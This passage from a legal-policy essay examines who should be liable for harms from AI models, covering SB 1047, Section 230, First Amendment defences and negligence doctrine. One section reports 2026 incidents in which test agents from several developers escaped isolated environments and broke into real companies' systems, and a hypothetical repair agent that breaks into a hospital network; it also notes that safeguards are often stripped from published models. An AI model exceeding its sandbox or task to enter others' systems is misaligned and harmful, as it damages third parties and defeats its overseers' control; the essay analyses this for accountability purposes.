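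Andreessen Horowitz has since accepted a few rules about models themselves. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm proposes that developers disclose who built a model, when they released it, what it is for and which languages it supports. None of these disclosures concerns safety tests, although the firm suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities. The firm would also let state courts continue to hear injury claims.

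a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* mainly proposes that courts adopt a "rebuttable presumption of user liability for prompted outputs". A court would begin by assuming that the person who wrote the prompt is responsible for the output, and the victim would have to show that the developer was at fault. a16z gives the example of a developer that deliberately designs a product to commit wrongdoing. The firm also says that nobody should get a "get-out-of-jail free" card, referring mainly to people who break the law with AI. Anthropic used almost the same phrase about developers when it argued against SB 3444.

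### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent critical harms, which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed autonomously. Other harms of comparable severity counted too.

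Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess the risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and send the state a statement of compliance. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported safety problems, and it called for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

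The rule on modified models conflicted most directly with the idea that users are responsible. If somebody spent less than $10 million on further training a covered model, the original developer's duty of care extended to the modified version. Above that amount, the duties passed to whoever modified it. Suppose a company publishes a model that cost $200 million, and a stranger spends $50,000 stripping out its safeguards and then uses it to attack a power grid. The company would not automatically have been liable, but it would have had to show that it took reasonable care. People strip safeguards from published models often enough that a careful company would have considered the possibility.

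Only the state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these safety rules. In the bill's final version, the attorney general could seek a penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation would be up to $20 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and injunctions. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, though they could still have brought ordinary negligence suits.

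OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did Ng, LeCun, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Fortune (2024) noted that some of the companies and AI leaders opposing the bill had earlier called for regulation. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Other critics thought the bill was vague, or that it would favor large companies over small ones and discourage developers from publishing their models.

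Ng's main complaint was that a developer could be liable because of what somebody else did with its model, which no developer could be sure of preventing. This objection was stronger against the draft he criticized in June than against the final bill. The draft required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. In August, after criticism from industry, Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", which does not require certainty. He also removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and reduced the shutdown requirement, but many opponents didn't change their minds.

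The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety, one of its sponsors. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the amendments, told the governor that the final version's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the complaint about liability in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, writing that people take such lawsuits for granted in nearly every other industry, "from cars to airplanes to medicine".

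The Senate passed the original bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day. Congress had never managed to pass a comparable bill, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) pointed out for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. One of his reasons, which resembled Ng's argument, was that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. But Newsom also thought it covered too few models. He wrote that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest "could give the public a false sense of security". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, asked whether the danger of both large and small models was a reason to regulate neither.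 The danger of small models is an odd reason to free the developers of large ones. Newsom did accept that AI needed safety protocols, and a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Foreseeable misuse and other people's crimes

In accident law, a second wrongdoer does not automatically excuse the first. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions because cars are not meant to crash. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that because crashes are common, a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station was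 liable along with the teenagers because it should have foreseen that listeners might drive recklessly.

The principle is that if an action is careless because someone else might then do wrong, that person's misconduct doesn't excuse it. This applies easily to the developer in the first section that skipped its biological weapons test. The test's only purpose is to prevent misuse, so the developer can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. Developers also publish lists of the misuses they consider most dangerous, and plaintiffs could quote those lists.

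Some precedents help developers when the misuse is a deliberate crime. In 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against companies alleged to have made and sold the ammonium nitrate in the Oklahoma City bomb. The court considered the bombers' crime an independent cause of the deaths. In 2001 New York's highest court ruled that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the connection between the manufacturers' marketing and the shootings was too remote.

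How much a developer resembles a fertilizer company depends on what the user told the model. A fertilizer company can't tell a bomber from a farmer, but a model's user may say outright what the help is for. A developer whose model helps anyway is more like a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a customer who has just threatened his neighbour. If the user instead splits the project into dozens of innocent-looking questions, the developer is in much the same position as the fertilizer company. A jury could distinguish these cases, but a presumption against either users or developers would treat them alike.

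### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Many economists and lawyers would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Andreessen Horowitz concedes that developers are better placed than users to make a model's design safer, but objects that the safeguards would often be too broad. A developer afraid of lawsuits might make its model refuse whole categories of questions or give only generic answers, and everyone else would have a worse product.

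This is a real loss, but negligence law already accounts for it. Suppose a filter for dangerous chemistry questions would cost $2 million a year to run and would keep honest chemists from getting answers worth $3 million to them. A careful developer would install it if it would prevent $10 million in expected harm. If the lost answers were worth $20 million, leaving it out would be reasonable. The firm itself recommends this comparison for claims of defective design. Its worry is therefore a good reason to make the comparison properly, but a weak reason to presume from the start that the user is to blame.

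The presumption could also stop victims from finding out whether the developer was careless. The firm says the presumption would let developers win many cases at the "motion to dismiss" stage, before either side normally has to hand over documents. A developer's decision to skip a test is usually recorded only in its own files. Start-ups would save money if weak claims were dismissed early, but a victim with a strong claim would struggle to rebut the presumption without those files.

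A terrorist who does $5 billion of damage probably can't pay for it, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't have deterred him. Andreessen Horowitz wants each defendant to pay only in proportion to its fault. If a jury assigned 90 percent of the fault to the attacker and 10 percent to the developer, the developer would pay $500 million and the victims would lose the other $4.5 billion. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, which many states have limited, the victims could collect the full $5 billion from the developer, though that seems harsh for a defendant only 10 percent at fault.

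But dividing the damages weakens the developer's reason to be careful. The biological weapons test cost $1 million and would have prevented $5 million in expected harm. A developer that expected to pay a tenth of the damages would avoid only $500,000 in expected damages by running the test, so skipping it would be cheaper.

Foreseeability doesn't help much in assigning responsibility when many parties contribute to a harm. In a critique of a Google plan for AI governance, Tech Policy Press notes that a harm may involve several companies, data sources and software tools, so that nobody can say where one party's responsibility ends. The user at the end of the sequence is the easiest to identify but may have had the least influence over what went wrong.

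### Knives, cars and explosives

People who think the user should be responsible often compare a model to a knife. Nobody can design a knife that cuts bread but not people, the danger is obvious to the buyer, and the maker cannot monitor or control how the knife is used after the sale. But a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, and if it runs the model on its own computers, it can also look for abuse and close accounts. The comparison works better for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer loses most of its control at release. Its decision to release the model is then the main thing a court could examine.

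Safety advocates prefer to compare AI models to cars. A drunk driver is responsible for the crash, but the manufacturer is responsible if the brakes were defective. The federal government has set safety standards for how companies build cars since the 1960s, and it sets them for aircraft too, so Perault's claim that governments have long regulated how technology is used, not how companies make it, holds for hammers but not for technology in general. However, engineers can measure how a brake performs and regulators have decades of crash data, while nobody can yet write an equally precise standard for a model that will get millions of different requests. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* argues that rules about development would be hard to define, would soon be out of date, and would let companies exploit loopholes. This objection is stronger against detailed technical standards than against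 a general duty of reasonable care.

The law regulates both the makers and the users of explosives. Manufacturers and dealers need federal licenses, and blasting is subject to strict liability. These rules suit a product that is dangerous in every use, but they would be a poor fit for most uses of a language model, since people mainly ask for help with things like emails and homework. However, a model is easier to copy than explosives are. If a thief steals the parameters of a model that can design a pathogen, any number of people could use it.

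Ng's comparison of AI models to electric motors has a similar limitation. A motor's maker shouldn't have to pay for the harm done by a guided bomb that contains the motor, but if the motor catches fire in a blender, the blender's owner can sue the motor's maker. The comparison is therefore little help in deciding who should be responsible when a model does something its user never wanted.

### When nobody misuses the model

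Several models did such things in the summer of 2026. The best known were the OpenAI agents that broke out of an isolated test and attacked Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a later investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four incidents in which the company's models entered real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly (not in the legal sense) and discounted evidence that the targets were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.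 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its models had done the same, and The Indian Express put the number of companies at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

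In each case the user was the developer, or someone testing the model with the developer's help. No customer had written a malicious prompt, and nobody had stolen the model. The developer chose the task and was far better able than anyone else to watch the model and stop it, so Google's point about visibility and control favours the victims. Even Andreessen Horowitz's presumption would make the developer liable, because it was the user who prompted the model. If an outside company had set up the test, a court might have to divide responsibility between the two, but neither could shift it to the public.

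A developer could still argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have predicted the escape. This argument would be hard to win, since companies isolate a model during such tests so that it can't reach real systems, and it became harder with each incident a company disclosed. After July 2026, no frontier developer could plausibly claim it had never considered the possibility.

The harder cases will come after release. In the previous section's hospital example, the customer gave the agent its instructions, so a presumption of user liability would start by blaming the customer. The customer may have been careless to leave the agent unattended, but it had no reason to suspect that the agent would break into other people's networks. The developer, not the customer, had skipped the test that would have revealed this.

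A legislature could reasonably treat the customer as something like an employer, who pays for harm that employees do in the course of their work. This would encourage customers to supervise their agents. But an employer can interview an applicant and call a former boss, while a customer has to rely mostly on what the developer says about the agent, so it would make little sense to exempt the developer from liability.

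### The senators' case for developer liability

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents on September 30, 2026, the chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that agents are products. If a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", as quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He also complained that AI executives admit their products are out of control and then immediately deny responsibility, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

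Hawley had already made the product argument in September 2025, when he and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. Hawley said that parents can sue when a defective toy car injures their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

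Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that state accident law was flexible enough to handle new technology, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. He was less confident about criminal law. Legislators wrote the hacking statutes for people, and prosecutors often have to prove intent. When an AI agent breaks into a system that no person wanted it to enter, there may be nobody who had the intent needed for a prosecution.

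Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so that victims could sue developers and deployers over attacks by their agents. The Act already allows some civil suits, but since 2001 it has expressly excluded claims for the negligent design of software. If an agent damaged a company's systems, the company would therefore have no claim under the Act even if it proved that the developer was careless, though it might have one under state law. Ohm wanted strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

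Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed to amend the same law with an AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Accounts differ on when developers would be liable. Roll Call says they would be liable for reckless design. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, writes that Hawley wanted "strict developer liability", though "strict" may just mean tough rather than liability without fault.

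The most detailed account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, by the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), gives two tests. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the developer in the hospital example, which skipped a common test, would probably be liable. It would not be liable under a recklessness rule. The customer, who suspected nothing, would not be liable under the bill. This is nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's starting presumption.

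Witnesses also described crimes involving a malicious user. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos said that a model had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its passwords and other credentials, 葉 reports. Making the developer liable in such a case wouldn't prevent the government from prosecuting the attacker.

Other members of Congress were working on developer liability at about the same time. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported that in October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act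 to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That would help people like the hospital's patients, who had no contract with the developer and never used its product.

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Sam Altman, whom Hawley had invited, did not attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It didn't say in the statement whether developers should pay when their agents cause damage.

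The day before the hearing, the heads of the leading AI companies signed their accord with President Trump, which states that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That statement is hard to reconcile with the view that only users are responsible. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a moral obligation does not entitle anyone to damages.

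## The argument that model output is protected speech

A developer otherwise liable under accident law may still have a free speech defense, since a language model mostly produces words. People who make this argument often conflate two claims. One is that Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from suits over what their users post, also covers what an AI model writes. The other is that the First Amendment protects a model's output, its code or its developer's choices.

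The difference matters because Congress can amend or repeal Section 230 by passing an ordinary law, but not the First Amendment. Courts that read the First Amendment broadly could also strike down safety rules, whereas Section 230 wouldn't stop Congress from requiring developers to test their models.

### Who created the content

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of "an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A person defamed on Facebook can therefore sue the author of the post but not Meta.

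The statute protects a company only for information provided by "another" content provider. It defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information, so a company that helps to create a harmful statement can lose its protection. Courts don't count every small contribution. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The court explained that a website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a libelous post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art.

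Suppose a parent asks an AI search tool what dose of a painkiller is safe for a small child, follows the answer, and the child is injured. If the tool displayed a stranger's forum post word for word, the parent could sue the stranger, but Section 230 would probably bar a suit against the developer because the stranger provided the information.

A summary is harder to classify. If ten posts gave the same wrong dose and the tool condensed them accurately, the developer could argue that other people provided the information. But if the posts were correct and the summary left out that the dose was for adults, the model created the dangerous statement, much as the website did by deleting "not". Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) lists summaries of user reviews among the questions courts have yet to settle. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*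 (2026) reports that one court held that the data broker LiveRamp was partly responsible for creating the dossiers it compiled on people. That ruling helps plaintiffs, although a summary is more like a search result than a dossier for sale is.

If the model composed a dosing plan that appears in no post, Section 230 probably does not protect the developer. The developer could reply that the model learned to write from other people's text. But the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that people also write by rearranging words they have read, and nobody thinks that excuses libel. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* uses his point to argue that AI companies are content creators. Even if Section 230 does not apply, the parent would still have to prove that the developer was careless or that the tool was a defective product.

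This test can discourage safety work. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that a developer might keep its immunity if it lets a model copy other people's text, but lose it if it trains the model to rewrite dangerous passages. Extending Section 230 to all output would fix this problem, but it would also protect careless developers. Negligence law already gives a developer some credit for the rewriting, since it is evidence of care.

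### Rulings and bills since 2023

In February 2023, during argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI "generates poetry" and "polemics". He thought such content went beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" and so wasn't protected by Section 230, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts. His remark has no legal force, and the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI and that a new approach was needed. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it shouldn't protect what chatbots write.

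A federal judge in California drew a similar line in March 2026, in two cases about fraudulent stock advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false statements. The judge refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230, writing that the scammers had supplied the idea, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by scammers, and he dismissed their suit. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June for a different reason, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). They had argued that Meta itself made false statements about a stock, and federal securities law barred them from bringing that claim under state law.

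The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also weakened Section 230 on August 10, 2026. It held that the statute is a defense against liability but doesn't give companies a right to avoid being sued. Defendants with such a right can usually appeal immediately if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, while others normally have to wait until the case ends. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that the statute was valuable mainly because it ended baseless suits early.

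Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill clarifying that Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies from claims over content their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). The bill would probably change little for the dosing plan, which Section 230 doesn't seem to cover, but it could settle the dispute over summaries. A 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn goes much further. It would repeal Section 230 after two years and require AI developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Repeal would also expose ordinary websites to suits over their users' comments. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) called the draft unlikely to advance in that form.

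### What the First Amendment might protect

A company will have difficulty using both Section 230 and free speech as defenses for the same words. Section 230 requires it to argue that someone else provided the words, while a free speech claim is more natural if the words are its own. TikTok ran into this problem in 2024, when a federal appeals court treated its recommendations as the company's own speech and so denied them Section 230 protection.

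Free-speech advocates have good reason to worry about lawsuits as well as censorship, since a large damages award can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that the alternative is to let the government decide what answers an AI may give. If a state could punish a developer because its chatbot criticized the governor, it would have considerable control over what people read. But a rule against such punishment needn't protect a false statement about a child's medicine.

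Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* sets out one reply, that a model's output isn't speech because the model only strings words together by probability, with no intention of communicating. That conclusion seems hasty, because the First Amendment also protects people's interest in receiving information, and a reader can learn from words that nobody meant.

Even if output is speech, older cases suggest that the protection has limits. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, partly out of concern for free expression, and held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from the faulty aeronautical charts in earlier cases, which it compared to a compass. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another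 appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers.

These cases would help a developer most when its model gives general information and the developer meant no harm. The developer that skipped its biological weapons test might argue that it was careless at worst, like the encyclopedia's publisher, and that the Constitution requires proof of something closer to intent. The victims would answer that the model gave one user detailed help with a particular project, which is more like professional advice than a book. Doctors, for example, are liable for negligent advice even though it consists of words.

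The claim about code also has some support. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did. A court might treat a model's parameters the same way, or give them less protection, since they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument or a story. But if releasing a model counted as pure speech, requiring a government agency's permission first would be a prior restraint, which courts almost never allow.

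Some of a developer's choices are also expressive, such as deciding how a model should discuss politics. That decision is at least comparable to a social media company's selection of posts, which the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) can be protected expression. Other choices, such as deciding not to run a $1 million safety test, are not expressive.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

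The best-known ruling on chatbot speech came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son had become attached to one of the company's chatbots before he died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts that the company relied on a long series of cases in which courts had dismissed suits blaming media companies for suicides and killings. Garcia replied that the company couldn't invoke its users' rights and that the chatbot's output wasn't speech.

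On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", and said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Courthouse News reported. She did not hold that chatbot output can't be speech, so the company could try again with better arguments and more evidence.

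Conway also let the product liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. Eric Goldman, a law professor, attacked both parts of the ruling in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought it obvious that words strung together are speech, and he called the line between an app's design and its content illusory, since nobody can describe the defect without discussing what the app does. He is probably right about the words. His second objection is weaker, because a court can ask whether an app should have checked its users' ages without judging anything the chatbot told them. (Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.)

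No higher court reviewed the ruling. Companies can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, though the free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case. Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, and an Illinois court had already taken nearly the opposite view in a case about the game platform Roblox. It rejected claims that Roblox was addictive, partly because the First Amendment still applies when expression is engaging.

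OpenAI has raised a related defense in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A court that accepted these arguments would treat ChatGPT much like the mushroom encyclopedia.

### Disclosure laws as compelled speech

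The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them, so developers can also use it against laws that require them to publish information. Elon Musk's company xAI did this when it sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

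The result of such a challenge depends heavily on how strictly the court reviews the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that laws dictating what someone says usually face strict scrutiny, which few survive. Courts are more lenient about commercial speech, such as advertising and information for buyers. To regulate such speech, the state generally has to show that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts are most lenient when the required statement is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome.

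On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's law on disclosing AI training data. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the training data summaries help people choose between models, but he didn't apply the most lenient standard. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

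Laws about safety reports, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, may be harder to defend because they require developers to assess risks as well as state facts. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law required them to give opinions about harmful content. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the danger, and scientists disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer describe its own precautions in its own words, and that testing whether a model helps with pathogens has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold don't think transparency laws are doomed, but they advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments.

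### Agents that break into computers

A speech defense would probably fail in the earlier hospital example, where a network-repair agent broke into a hospital group's systems and 120 patients died. The agent worked by writing commands, as human hackers do, and courts don't treat a break-in as expression just because someone typed it. The families would be suing over equipment that stopped working, not over an idea the agent communicated. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect the developer either, since no other person provided the commands.

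An agent can also do harm purely by writing to people. If it emailed a nurse, pretended to be from the IT department and obtained her password, its only act would be speech in the ordinary sense, but the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the model had only explained a type of security flaw to someone who later used the explanation to break in, because a person would have read the information and decided what to do with it, as with a book.

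The wording of the hacking laws gives developers a better defense to hacking claims than the speech argument does. On August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI browser off Amazon's website. The browser's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not the assistant or Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

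That reasoning is hard to apply to the hospital. The court noted that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Perplexity's users had asked it to visit Amazon, whereas nobody asked the repair agent to enter the hospital's network. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, contrasts the ruling with the case of Robert Morris, who released a self-spreading program in 1988 and was convicted under the same Act, with no user to share the responsibility. He also reports a general view that OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't violate the Act when their models entered outside systems in the summer of 2026, partly because of the problem of intent that Paul Ohm described to senators. That problem doesn't arise in a negligence claim.

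### Whether AI needs its own Section 230

If Section 230 doesn't cover AI, Congress could write a similar law that does. Supporters argue that Section 230 spared young internet companies from ruinous lawsuits and that AI companies need the same freedom to grow. Section 230 made search engines and social media possible, according to Reason.

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had excused CompuServe, which didn't moderate. Websites therefore had a reason not to remove harmful posts, and none of them could read everything their users wrote. AI developers, by contrast, train the model that produces the words and can test it before release. Under Section 230, the victim of a harmful post can still sue its author. Only the developer is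 responsible for a dosing plan that its model invented, so a similar immunity for AI would take more from victims than Section 230 does.

It is also unclear how much of the internet's growth was due to Section 230. American companies also had a huge domestic market and plenty of venture capital. AI companies have grown very quickly since 2022 even though many lawyers doubted that the statute covered chatbots, so they haven't needed certainty about immunity so far. A series of large verdicts might change that.

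Critics reply that social media shows the harm such protection can do. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is Not Fit for AI* cites polarization, addiction and damage to teenagers' mental health. In January 2026 TikTok and Snap settled a case alleging that their platforms had deliberately addicted and harmed children, leaving Meta and YouTube to face trial (Associated Press, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial*, 2026). The settlements don't prove the allegations, and researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. It is also unclear how much Section 230 is to blame, since a Massachusetts court has held that it doesn't bar claims over Instagram's design (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*).

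A more convincing criticism is that early dismissals kept evidence out of court. For years, social media companies could often end a suit before handing over internal research about their products, so it was harder to tell which claims were strong. A similar immunity for AI could keep developers' test results out of court, and so might Andreessen Horowitz's presumption of user liability.

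## The argument that liability slows innovation and hurts small firms

People who want a new Section 230 for AI worry that lawsuits would slow the technology's growth. Business leaders and scholars have long said the same about liability in general. In 1990 the management scholar Michael Porter called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) quotes him before testing the idea. Critics of AI liability also say that large companies can absorb the cost of lawsuits and rules while start-ups can't. That is a separate claim, because a rule might slow the largest developers and leave start-ups alone.

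### A release that a liable developer would withhold

The argument is strongest when a product mostly benefits people other than its maker. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $80 million, give everyone else $300 million in benefits, and carry $100 million of expected harm, meaning the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Releasing it would give society an expected net gain of $280 million. But a developer that has to pay for all the harm expects to lose $20 million, so it withholds the model and society misses out on that gain.

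Nobody in this example is careless, but the developer pays for all of the harm and receives only 21 percent of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept far less, only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. Some evidence suggests that companies also gain from AI models they didn't build. When Italy banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI lagged by about 8.7 percent, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues. But share prices during a short ban reflect investors' expectations rather than the firms' actual losses.

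The example is a much stronger argument against strict liability and unpredictable courts than against ordinary negligence law. A developer owes the $100 million under strict liability, or if courts mistake careful developers for careless ones. But under a negligence rule that courts apply accurately, a developer that took every worthwhile precaution owes nothing, so it would release the model and keep its $80 million. Unpredictable liability is a real concern with AI agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that without a method for dividing fault between users and developers, either victims go uncompensated or developers face liability so hard to predict that it discourages innovation.

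The developer might also avoid the loss by raising its price. If its customers receive most of the $300 million, the developer could charge them another $20 million and still leave them far better off. This wouldn't work if competitors kept prices down, or if most of the benefit went to people who never paid for the model.

### A precaution that an immune developer would skip

Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the precaution saves society twice what it costs. A developer immune from lawsuits would save nothing in damages by spending the $50 million, so liability would give it no reason to do so.

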